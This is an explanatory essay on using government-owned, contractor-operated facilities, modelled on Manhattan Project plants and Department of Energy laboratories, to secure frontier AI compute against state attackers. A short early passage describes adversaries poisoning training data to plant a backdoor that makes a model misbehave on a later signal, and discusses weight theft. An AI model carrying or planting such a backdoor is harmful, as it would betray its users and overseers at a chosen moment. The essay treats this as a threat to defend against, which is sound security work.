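# Government-owned, contractor-operated facilities as a template for secure frontier AI compute

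## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, and why consider one for AI?

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility is a site where the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor, usually a company or a university, employs the managers and staff. The United States built its first atomic bombs at such sites during the Manhattan Project, and contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Some AI security researchers now propose the same arrangement for the computing centers that train the most capable AI models, because they doubt that the companies building these models can keep out the strongest foreign intelligence services on their own.

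### Owning, operating and protecting

Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory based in New Mexico, explains in its history of the model that the government sets the missions and owns the site, buildings and equipment, while the contractor provides the employees and managers. For example, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, works in a federal building, on federal machines, toward goals that federal officials set, but is paid by Triad National Security, the company that holds the contract.

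At a government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) site, federal employees do the work. In *Director's Corner*, Anderson, writing as director of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, called it the only GOGO national laboratory. In a contractor-owned, contractor-operated (COCO) arrangement, a company owns and runs the plant, and the government is a customer. Most defense suppliers work this way, filling the Pentagon's orders from their own factories.

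All three names indicate who owns a site and who runs it, but not who is responsible for its security, which includes writing the rules, checking the staff, posting the guards and taking the blame after a theft. Security is the whole reason to consider the model for AI, so it helps to distinguish it from ownership and daily control. Ownership means holding title to the plant and deciding what becomes of it when a contract ends. Security means having the duty and authority to keep spies and saboteurs out. Daily control means deciding whom to hire and which jobs the machines run.

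Two deals from the summer of 2026 show how freely these can combine. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to rent a data center campus in Ohio and that the chipmaker NVIDIA was in talks to back the deal with a guarantee worth about $250 billion. Smith describes the campus as federally owned, but that would not make it a GOCO facility. OpenAI would be a tenant, paying rent to train its own models for its own customers, whereas the government pays a GOCO operator to do government work. As landlord, the government would have a say over who enters the server halls and how they are secured only if the lease or a law provided for it.

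The other deal starts from security requirements. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud for US intelligence and defense agencies (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The machines will sit in data centers accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms and buildings where US agencies handle their most closely held secrets. Companies will control the daily work under the government's security standards. If accreditation can bring a company's cloud under government security rules, anyone who favors a GOCO cluster has to explain what federal ownership would add.

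### What there is to steal

A frontier cluster is a data center, or a linked group of them, that a company uses to train the most capable AI models. It contains racks of specialized chips, fast links that let large numbers of chips share a single computation, and the power and cooling to keep them running. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

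A language model begins as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with no useful content. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given suitable chips and knowledge of how its parts fit together.

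Someone who steals an AI model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A company can also watch how customers use a model on its own servers and cut off the dangerous ones, but it can't supervise the use of a stolen copy or take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

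Weights are at least compact, which makes them easier to guard. They fill terabytes, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying such a file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Two terabytes would leave a building in under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, but would take about six months at one megabit per second. A defender who can keep the weights in a few places and restrict the connections out of them therefore has a real advantage.

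A fortified cluster would do much less to protect the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress than to protect model weights. This knowledge, the subject of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sits in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to give some of it away.

### Why a state would want it

Saving money on training is probably a state's lesser motive for stealing a model. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, has drafted a security standard mainly for developers close to automating AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that at that point, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company. A state that copied such a model would gain the means to build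 its successors. Even a state that could not use the model might want to stop a rival from having it.

An attacker with that second aim could commit sabotage by damaging the cluster, or by adding corrupted material to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves on a later signal. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign power that plants a backdoor for use in wartime. The victim might notice nothing for years, because the model would still work and sell normally.

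It is hard to judge from public evidence how much of this has happened. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models since late 2024. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. China dismissed the accusation, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). If the agencies are right, the companies strongly want American capabilities, but this does not show that they stole weights. Guards around a cluster would not prevent distillation, because the outputs are meant to leave the building.

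An incident at Anthropic comes somewhat closer. According to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's post, an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Using a model without permission is still a lesser breach than stealing its weights. But public cases are a poor guide to what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

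### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same scale in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
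| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

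An SL4 system "can likely" stop most attacks of its class, while the more cautious definition of SL5 says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if some state would make that developer one of its very few highest-priority targets. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, made the same point about a national AI project in a correction that AI Frontiers printed, saying that SL5 is necessary only if keeping such operations out is strategically critical.

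Experts disagree widely about the upper levels. Some of those RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, a government-owned cluster would be very expensive and still fail to protect the weights from such an operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so their draft concentrates on things that take a long time to put in place, such as buildings and hardware.

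Developers appear to be well short of that. Attack Surface AI puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not states. That is one commentator's estimate, though Anthropic's own policy supports it. As quoted by AI Lab Watch, Anthropic described the ASL-3 security standard it said it had implemented as protection against most attackers, excluding state programs "that specifically target us".

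### Skill on one side, powers on the other

Part of this gap comes from incentives. Nevo argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or corrupted model could cause, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that spends heavily on security gives an advantage to rivals that don't. Subsidies or regulation might correct both problems while keeping the clusters privately owned.

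The other part is harder to fix with money, because governments can do things that companies cannot. Staff vetting is an example. For a US security clearance, investigators check an applicant's criminal and financial records, and may interview friends and relatives or require a polygraph test. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier private substitute, which they call the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. They leave open whether any private scheme can be good enough, or whether developers will need classified contracts or new legislation.

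Governments also have an advantage over companies in counterintelligence. A government that spies on foreign intelligence agencies may learn of an operation before it reaches its target, and it can test a site's defenses with methods that commercial testers do not have. For this reason, Nevo wants US intelligence and military hackers to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and no company's security department can be expected to stop a military attack.

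Governments do not reliably keep secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. After Edward Snowden took classified files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency began monitoring its trusted staff for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be threats. Still, governments have long and sometimes painful experience defending against other states, and they have legal powers that developers lack.

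AI developers know how to train frontier models, and a government that wanted to run a cluster by itself would have to hire engineers with that expertise away from them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, doubted that the best engineers would accept isolation for a government project. He said that if they were told to live in rural North Dakota, they would go to a startup instead.

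A GOCO facility appears to let the government and an AI developer work together without either having to learn the other's job, so Nevo's proposal for government-owned SL5 data centers uses the national laboratories as its template. But the United States developed that arrangement for bombs, shells and government research, with the government as the main or only customer. A frontier AI cluster produces model weights, which its developer wants to start using quickly to serve paying customers. The question is whether the same division of ownership, security and daily control can protect the weights and still let the developer use them.

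## How did the wartime plants come to be owned by the state and run by companies?

Before the Second World War, the US Army relied heavily on its own factories for munitions. Congress authorized national arsenals in 1794. In 1920, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act*, it required the Secretary of War to have Army supplies made in government factories wherever that was economical. The arsenals were government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) plants staffed by federal employees. By 1940 they could supply only about 5 percent of the munitions that a global war was likely to require.

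Private companies knew how to make explosives and cartridges in quantity, but they did not want to pay for the plants. After a decade of depression, many businessmen expected hard times to return once the war ended, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*. They saw a new munitions plant as a risky, short-term investment.

### The ordnance plants of 1940

Congress paid for the plants itself. An act of July 2, 1940 (U.S. Congress, 1940) authorized the Secretary of War to build arms plants on military posts or elsewhere, and to have them run by either "Government personnel" or "selected qualified commercial manufacturers". The Secretary could sign contracts without advertising for bids, pay suppliers and builders up to 30 percent of the price in advance, and later lease or sell the plants. The act left the choice of operator to the War Department, which mostly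 chose contractors.

The act also barred the department from paying a company its costs plus a percentage of those costs, but allowed it to pay costs plus a fixed fee. A contractor that earns 5 percent on costs of $10 million makes $500,000, and can double its profit by letting the costs double. A fee agreed in advance removes that incentive, though it gives the contractor little reason to keep costs down.

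A defense appropriation in June 1940 soon led to the world's largest smokeless powder plant, near Charlestown, Indiana, according to Indiana Public Media. At the wartime peak, companies ran 77 government-owned ammunition plants. A firm that already made explosives or cartridges could quickly move its managers and methods into a new plant and hire workers without following civil service rules. In a variant described by American Affairs, the Defense Plant Corporation, another federal body, kept title to factories but leased them to companies with an option to buy.

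The government also took on risks that companies would not accept. In 1940, the chemical company DuPont signed a contract to build and run an ordnance plant at Morgantown, West Virginia. The contract included an extremely broad indemnity, a promise by the government to cover the company's losses. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) notes that such clauses were apparently not unusual at the time. The Court of Federal Claims was still deciding questions about the DuPont indemnity in November 2002.

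### DuPont at Hanford

The Army Corps of Engineers already had this arrangement available when it took over the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. The Manhattan Project employed an estimated 500,000 to 600,000 people, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), and some historians count more than 200 sites. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, needed two materials that could fuel a bomb: plutonium, which does not occur in useful amounts in nature, and uranium-235, a rare form of uranium.

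The job of producing plutonium went first to DuPont and required an enormous increase in scale. Scientists at the University of Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942, in a stack of graphite and uranium they called a pile, which we would now call a nuclear reactor. Physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, gives its power as 0.2 kilowatts. The production plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was to have three piles of 250,000 kilowatts, each more than a million times as powerful as the experimental one.

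Some of the Chicago scientists wanted to build the plant themselves. Groves recalled in his memoir, in a passage reprinted by the blog Isegoria, that in October 1942 several of them asked for 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. They said that with this staff they could design and build the plant rapidly, and that a private company or perhaps the civil service could then run it. Groves thought this absurd. Construction eventually took as many as 45,000 workers at once and strained even DuPont.

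The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces a document in which the government, DuPont and the university set down their duties. The government chose the site, bought about 220 square miles of land and leased another 400 around it to control who lived there. It supplied the uranium, and its contracting officer decided how many piles to build. DuPont designed, built and ran the plant. The university did the research and had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont could act on it. DuPont would hand over the finished plutonium at the plant, and the government would then take full responsibility for it.

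DuPont managed the work every day, but it could not decide how much capacity to build and needed outside scientists to approve its designs, so the roles were divided more finely than "the state owns and the company runs". The university also ran a smaller plutonium plant in Tennessee, which DuPont had designed and built. DuPont lent it experienced staff, some of whom later moved to Hanford.

The arrangement had to keep the work secret as well as produce plutonium. Few people at Hanford knew the whole plan. Engineers and supervisors learned what they had to do but not why, and construction workers knew nothing of the plant's purpose. All three parties agreed in the memorandum that extreme secrecy had hurt the speed and quality of the work and would continue to do so, but they accepted this.

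### One dollar, and no liability

DuPont did not want the job. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to Chicago without learning why they were needed, and in October it agreed to help design a plant to separate plutonium, still without knowing how the plutonium would be made. The government explained the project only in November. DuPont staff then spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obstacle that appeared fatal. The company said it had no experience of nuclear physics or radioactivity, and suggested that the government first compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. A committee of five, three of them DuPont employees, made that comparison in December. The government asked DuPont again, and the company signed a preliminary contract on December 21.

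DuPont had other reasons to hesitate. Smyth records that it had already taken on as much war work as its organization could comfortably handle. The work was also dangerous. If the cooling water to a pile failed for even a few seconds and the safety devices did not work, the uranium could burn or explode and spread radioactive smoke over an area that the authorities would have to evacuate. Nobody could reliably estimate that risk, because nobody had ever run such a plant.

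President Roosevelt's backing helped settle the matter. Crawford Greenewalt, who led much of DuPont's work on Hanford and later became its president, recalled in remarks quoted by the Nuclear Museum that after the President's assurance, "it became a question of patriotic duty". DuPont still bargained hard over terms, most of which were meant to protect the company rather than increase its profits.

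The best known of these terms is DuPont's fee of one dollar on top of its costs, which was set because the company insisted on working without profit. Groves wrote that even the dollar was included only for legal reasons. The government reimbursed DuPont's direct costs and paid allowances toward its general overheads, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend. DuPont refused a profit to protect its reputation. Critics had accused it of profiteering from gunpowder in the First World War, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it was still smarting from the charge.

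According to the excerpt from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, the government paid DuPont its dollar soon after Japan's surrender, before the full term of the contract had run. Government auditors objected, and DuPont had to give back 33 cents. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, however, DuPont didn't collect its dollar until 1950, because the contract took so long to close.

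The indemnity was worth far more to DuPont than any fee. DuPont promised to work as safely as its judgment and the scientists' advice allowed, but it refused responsibility for the results of that judgment or for its employees' acts on the project. The government accepted that responsibility. The parties reasoned that a company doing the work only for the war effort should not have to risk its own resources on hazards no one could measure. This was probably the only way to get DuPont to sign, but it meant that the government, as owner, would pay for its operator's mistakes.

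DuPont also gave up all patents from the work. Keeping them might have given it a privileged position in atomic energy, built at public expense, and critics could have accused it of profiteering again. For the same reason, it vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, after it secured a promise of a new atomic research laboratory. But in 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials, again for one dollar and on the same terms.

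The government therefore got the services of a major industrial company without giving it a share in the product. But the arrangement lacked the usual discipline of profit and loss. DuPont would gain nothing directly by cutting costs and lose little by overspending, so Groves had to rely on the company's competence, its concern for its reputation, and close supervision.

### Two plants at Oak Ridge and a laboratory in New Mexico

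At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Army built two plants that used different methods to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. One of them, Y-12, used electromagnets. The University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley developed the process, the engineering firm Stone and Webster built the plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company owned by Eastman Kodak, ran it. Groves telephoned Tennessee Eastman's general manager on Christmas Eve 1942 to ask the company to take the job. At its wartime peak, the company employed about 22,000 people there.

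K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which the lighter form of uranium gas passes through porous barriers slightly faster than the heavier form. The plant had to repeat this step about 3,000 times. It covered 40 acres under one roof, in a U shape with sides half a mile long, and cost $512 million, according to the Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the gaseous diffusion plant*. Workers broke ground in September 1943, and the plant began operating in February 1945.

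Groves divided the work on K-25 among more companies than he had at Hanford. The M. W. Kellogg Company created a subsidiary, Kellex, to design the plant. The Army's construction history, compiled by the Manhattan District (1947), lists J. A. Jones and Ford, Bacon and Davis among the main construction contractors. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a subsidiary of Union Carbide, would run the plant. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* shows that Carbide had that assignment by January 1943, eight months before construction started, which gave it plenty of time to prepare.

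Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was a laboratory rather than a factory, and the University of California ran it under contract, employing the scientists who designed the bomb. The contract number, W-7405-ENG-36, is on the title page of Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project*. The Army owned the site, had the buildings put up and guarded the gates, but Soviet spies still got bomb secrets out.

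By the end of 1945, Hanford had cost about $390 million, Y-12 about $478 million and Los Alamos about $74 million. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) gives the cost of the whole Manhattan Project as $2 billion. These three sites and K-25 account for nearly three quarters of that total. The government paid for and owned almost everything, including a town of 40,000 people at Oak Ridge.

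The Army ran very little of the project itself. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, an official history, that it kept only enough officers and civilian employees at each site to administer the contract, maintain security and oversee the work. When the project passed to civilian control at the start of 1947, contractors employed 38,000 people, while the government had about 4,000 civilian employees and 2,000 military personnel. Roughly one worker in seven was therefore on the government's staff. The share was about one in ten at Hanford and one in four at Los Alamos, where many soldiers served.

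The government kept firm control despite its small staffs. Groves set all policy from Washington, and Colonel (later General) Kenneth Nichols made the important administrative decisions from Oak Ridge. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3*, Nichols recalled that from 1944 he could sign contracts of up to $5 million himself and needed only Groves's approval for larger ones.

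The government could also shut down work or replace an operator without losing the plant. On December 26, 1946, it told Tennessee Eastman to cut back at Y-12. In a notice reprinted by the Y-12 National Security Complex, the works manager told employees that the government had made the decision, not the company. Carbide took over as operator in May 1947.

### Why the scientists did not become civil servants

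W. Kenneth Davis, a senior official of the postwar atomic program and later deputy secretary of energy, thought it would have been nearly impossible, even in wartime, for Groves to put all these people on the federal payroll (Davis, in *GOCO History in DOE*). The managers, scientists and engineers the project needed would not have come as government employees, and hiring them that way would have slowed the work.

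According to Dale and Moy, most of the scientists preferred to work for universities or companies, which offered more freedom and better salaries, and did not want to join the military or the civil service. At Los Alamos, Groves first planned to make the scientists Army officers, but the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

Recruiting individuals was perhaps the lesser problem for the factories. Groves needed several thousand chemical engineers who already knew how to work together on a huge plant, with purchasing departments, draftsmen and supervisors to support them. A contract with DuPont gave him all of that at once. A government agency that hired the same people one by one would still have had to turn them into an organization.

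Federal pay could cause disputes even when the usual rules did not apply. The new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the project, was exempt from civil service regulations and used the exemption to pay its general counsel $14,000 a year, $4,000 more than an assistant attorney general earned. In the Senate in early 1947, Bourke Hickenlooper and others complained that the Commission was turning authority meant for exceptional cases into a separate personnel system. The complaints would surely have been louder if thousands of scientists had been on the same payroll.

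This testimony calls for some caution because much of it comes from people inside the system. Davis had helped run the atomic program, and Dale worked for Sandia, a laboratory that depends on the GOCO model. Nobody tried to staff Hanford or Los Alamos with civil servants, so nobody knows how badly that would have gone. But the scientists' preferences are well documented, and in 1942 the government had no time to experiment.

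### Keeping the contractors in peacetime

The end of the war removed that excuse. After months of debate in Congress over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Under the act, the Commission would own all fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it in quantity. Private companies could not enter the nuclear weapons business themselves, but the Commission could hire them to operate its plants.

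Hewlett and Duncan point out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have let the Atomic Energy Commission run all its facilities with its own employees. But the commissioners decided to keep the contractors before taking over on January 1, 1947. According to Hewlett and Duncan, they already had enough problems without rebuilding the whole enterprise and, more importantly, they thought contractor operation was good public administration.

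David Lilienthal, the chairman, had spent a decade at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that built dams and supplied power across the South, and had come to believe strongly that people close to the work should make the important decisions. But the TVA had built its dams with its own employees, so his experience there did not point only toward contractors. Groves had used contractors while keeping control highly centralized, which suggests that hiring a contractor does not by itself give people at the site much freedom.

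I would give the practical reason more weight than Hewlett and Duncan do.

At the handover, the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, had no more than a dozen employees of his own in Washington, and the program would have collapsed without the Army officers who were still running it. The Commission could therefore hardly have taken 38,000 contractor employees onto its payroll, whatever its members believed about administration.

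Some operators did want to leave. The University of Chicago thought managing nuclear production was incompatible with its educational mission, and Monsanto, a chemical company, took over the laboratory the university had run at Oak Ridge. The University of California stayed at Los Alamos but gave up Sandia, which turned Los Alamos's designs into weapons that factories could make. The Commission persuaded the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia. In both cases the site, the equipment and most of the work stayed where they were.

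### What the arrangement depended on

Wartime urgency explains the most unusual terms. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar, and the government took on nearly unlimited liability, because both believed that Germany might build a bomb first. In the Hanford memorandum, DuPont recorded its understanding that speed, assured production and safety mattered more than cost. But urgency mattered more for starting the system than for keeping it going, since the contracts continued for decades after the war.

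The government also lacked the expertise it needed, and no single contractor had all of it. The University of Chicago understood the physics of plutonium but could not build a factory, and DuPont, which could, had never handled radioactive material. The Army brought them together, paid both, and could require one to check the other's work.

The plants had only one customer, which helped. DuPont could not have sold plutonium to anyone else and had no reason to make more than the government ordered. No one at Hanford had to weigh a commercial deadline against a security rule or decide which buyers could be trusted with the product.

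After the war, the Atomic Energy Act kept a commercial market from forming. Dale and Moy say the ban on a private nuclear weapons industry spared the Commission's early contractors the conflict-of-interest charges already troubling the Defense Department. RAND, for example, began in 1946 as a research unit that Douglas Aircraft ran for the Air Force. Douglas came to believe that the Air Force was favoring other companies in aircraft orders to look fair, while the Air Force thought Douglas was neglecting RAND and making too much money from it. They ended the contract in 1948, and RAND became an independent nonprofit.

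## How does a management and operating contract divide ownership, direction and daily control?

The Atomic Energy Commission kept its wartime contractors, and in 1951 it told Congress that its relationship with them resembled, in some respects, the one between an industrial company and its branch offices. The Commission set the objectives and decided how each site fitted into the national program, and the operator ran the site. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons plants and laboratories in 1977 through a short-lived intermediate agency, still works this way. Since 1983 it has called the arrangement a management and operating contract.

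### Four principles and four criteria

The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) reprints four principles from the 1951 report:

1. The operator recognizes that the Commission is responsible under the law for the atomic energy program.
2. The Commission recognizes that the operator is an established organization with proven technical and administrative abilities.
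3. The operator recognizes that the Commission needs full access to information about the work, and the power to control and supervise it as the Commission finds necessary.
4. Both recognize that the operator should use its own initiative and ingenuity as far as the law allows.

The Commission thus kept the right to intervene anywhere while promising to let its operators manage, but it did not define where its control ended and their discretion began. Most of the later disputes over these contracts stem from that ambiguity. If a federal official orders a laboratory to change how it buys equipment, for example, the official can cite the right of control, and the laboratory's director can cite the promise to let operators manage.

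Federal purchasing rules approached the matter from another side, by asking which jobs suit such a contract in the first place. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6*, part of the rulebook that most federal agencies follow when they buy anything, gave four criteria:

1. The work needs facilities that the government owns or controls, for instance because national defense requires it or because private companies can't or won't use their own.
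2. The government has to keep a special, close relationship with the operator and its staff in areas such as safety, security, cost control and site conditions.
3. The work is wholly or at least substantially separate from the operator's other business, if it has any.
4. The work is closely related to the agency's mission and continues for a long time, so the government needs to ensure continuity and an orderly handover if the operator changes.

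The criteria for identifying a management and operating contract were loose, since the regulation said only that they could "generally be applied". In 1984 a legal opinion approved the contract form for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, which involves neither nuclear work nor research. The Department of Energy later reviewed its management and operating contracts and cut the number from about 52 to 29. One of those it dropped was for the air service between Albuquerque and Los Alamos.

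### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a simplification of the whole purchasing rulebook. The new text for special contracts appeared that September without the four criteria (Edwards, 2025, *FAR Council Issues Changes to 4 Parts of Acquisition Regulation*). The drafters moved much of the advice they cut from other passages into a separate guidance document, but *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17 and 45*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, lists the criteria among the passages they simply removed.

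The loss of the criteria has some legal weight. Under the old text, an agency could authorize a management and operating contract only if it was consistent with the situations they described. The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation drops that condition but keeps a definition that requires the contract to be for a government-owned or government-controlled research, development, special production or testing facility that primarily serves one or more of the agency's major programs. The requirements for a government facility and a link to the agency's mission therefore survive in some form. The work no longer has to be separate from the operator's other business, though contracting officers must still deal with conflicts of interest before they sign.

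The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025) told the department's contracting offices to follow the new text starting November 3, 2025, but a chapter of the department's guide dated February 2026 still lists all four criteria. The FAR Council has since begun to make the changes permanent. The law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers the proposals for this part and for the part on research centers. For now, the criteria are best read as a description of what the department thinks it is doing rather than as requirements it still has to meet.

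The head of the agency must personally authorize each contract. An operator may not supervise federal employees, decide basic government policy or exercise police powers other than guarding the plant. The contract must give the government "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions.

An agency also needs authority from Congress to use a management and operating contract, and only the Department of Energy has ever used one. NASA and Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had no such authority, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016). Both agencies still have GOCO laboratories under other kinds of contract. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for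 NASA, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. A GOCO site therefore doesn't require a management and operating contract, although the Department of Energy's version is the most developed.

### How work and money move

Suppose the department wants one of its laboratories to test a new material for reactor fuel. Congress has already voted the money, usually as a line for that laboratory in the department's budget. A program office in Washington then issues a work authorization, an order that assigns the task under the existing contract. Because that contract covers a very broad range of work, the department doesn't have to negotiate a new one. Department officials told GAO that they could add or change requirements this way, sometimes within weeks.

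The laboratory's managers decide who does the tests and how, hire people, and buy what they need. The operator pays suppliers by check from a special bank account, and the Treasury covers the checks overnight. The operator therefore never has to finance the government's work from its own funds, which matters when a site spends a billion dollars or more a year. The operator's accounting system connects to the department's, and it submits an annual statement of the costs it has incurred. The department's Inspector General audits the operator but relies on the operator's own internal auditors for much of the checking.

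The Department of Energy also writes its directives, or standing orders, into the contract. These cover much of how a site runs, including its security. Federal staff in a field office at or near the site monitor whether the operator complies. The department has few people for this work. It reports having about 14,000 employees for everything it does, while its operators employ about 100,000.

The operator is usually a company that exists only to run one site. The department generally requires the winning bidder to set up such a company, and the parent organizations must guarantee its performance. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, belongs to the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The department says it requires a separate company because it has to share sensitive information with the operator and wants to control conflicts of interest.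 The company can take outside work only where the contract allows it, but customers other than the department were still spending about $3 billion a year at these sites in the mid-2010s.

The rule has exceptions. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists Stanford, Princeton and Iowa State University as holding their contracts directly. The department evidently considers a university with an ordinary campus to run separate enough for its purposes, and such a university sells little that competes with the laboratory's work.

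When an operator loses its contract, the new company takes over the buildings and most of the workforce, and mainly replaces senior managers. To make this possible, the department oversees the pension and retirement health plans, reviews executives' pay and involves itself in labor relations. A private owner could hardly tolerate a customer with that much say over its staff. But without that influence, every change of operator would put the site's accumulated skill at risk, and the department could not credibly threaten to replace an operator.

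### What the operator earns

An operator can earn a fee on top of its reimbursed costs. Under the department's guide, officials first decide whether any fee is appropriate for a laboratory. If one is, they work out the fee base, which is roughly the spending that counts toward the fee, and look up the maximum for that amount in a schedule. They then adjust the figure for eight factors and take into account any tax advantages the operator has. The result may not exceed 75 percent of what a non-laboratory operator would get for the same work.

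Part or all of the operator's fee depends on performance. Each year the department rates the operator against goals it set in advance. On the standard federal scale, the operator earns 91 to 100 percent of the performance-based fee for an "excellent" rating, no more than half for "satisfactory", and nothing for "unsatisfactory".

The Department of Energy sharply cut the fee of Los Alamos's operator after a waste accident in 2014. That February, a drum of radioactive waste from the laboratory burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southeastern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository stopped taking waste for almost three years. The operator at the time, Los Alamos National Security, could have earned a fee of roughly $63 million for that fiscal year, or about 3 percent of the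 site's budget of about $2 billion. The department paid it about $6 million.

Losing $57 million in expected income is serious for the parent companies, but the government paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the repository's recovery. The risk of losing the fee can motivate an operator, but withholding it can't fully compensate the government.

Officials can also accidentally weaken the fee as an incentive. Some contracts have let an operator carry an unearned fee into the next year and try for it again. The department's guide warns that this "rollover" gives the contractor a chance to earn the same fee more than once, and tells officials to consider how it affects motivation.

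Good ratings can also earn a laboratory's operator extra years on its contract, usually up to a total term of 20 years, which may matter more to a university than money. In 2006, the University of Chicago's company won a five-year contract to run Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago, with the chance to earn 15 more years. It had earned 12 of those by the time the Office of Science compiled its list.

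### Accidents, inventions and taxes

DuPont would not build Hanford until the government promised to cover its losses. Today's operators get similar protection from the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a system of indemnities for nuclear accidents in the late 1950s. The act now applies to every Department of Energy contract that carries a risk of public liability from such an accident. In March 2024, Congress extended it until the end of 2065, though the department's guide still gives the old expiry date of December 31, 2025. The indemnity covers harm to the public from nuclear incidents, so it would not protect an operator if a spy stole its files.

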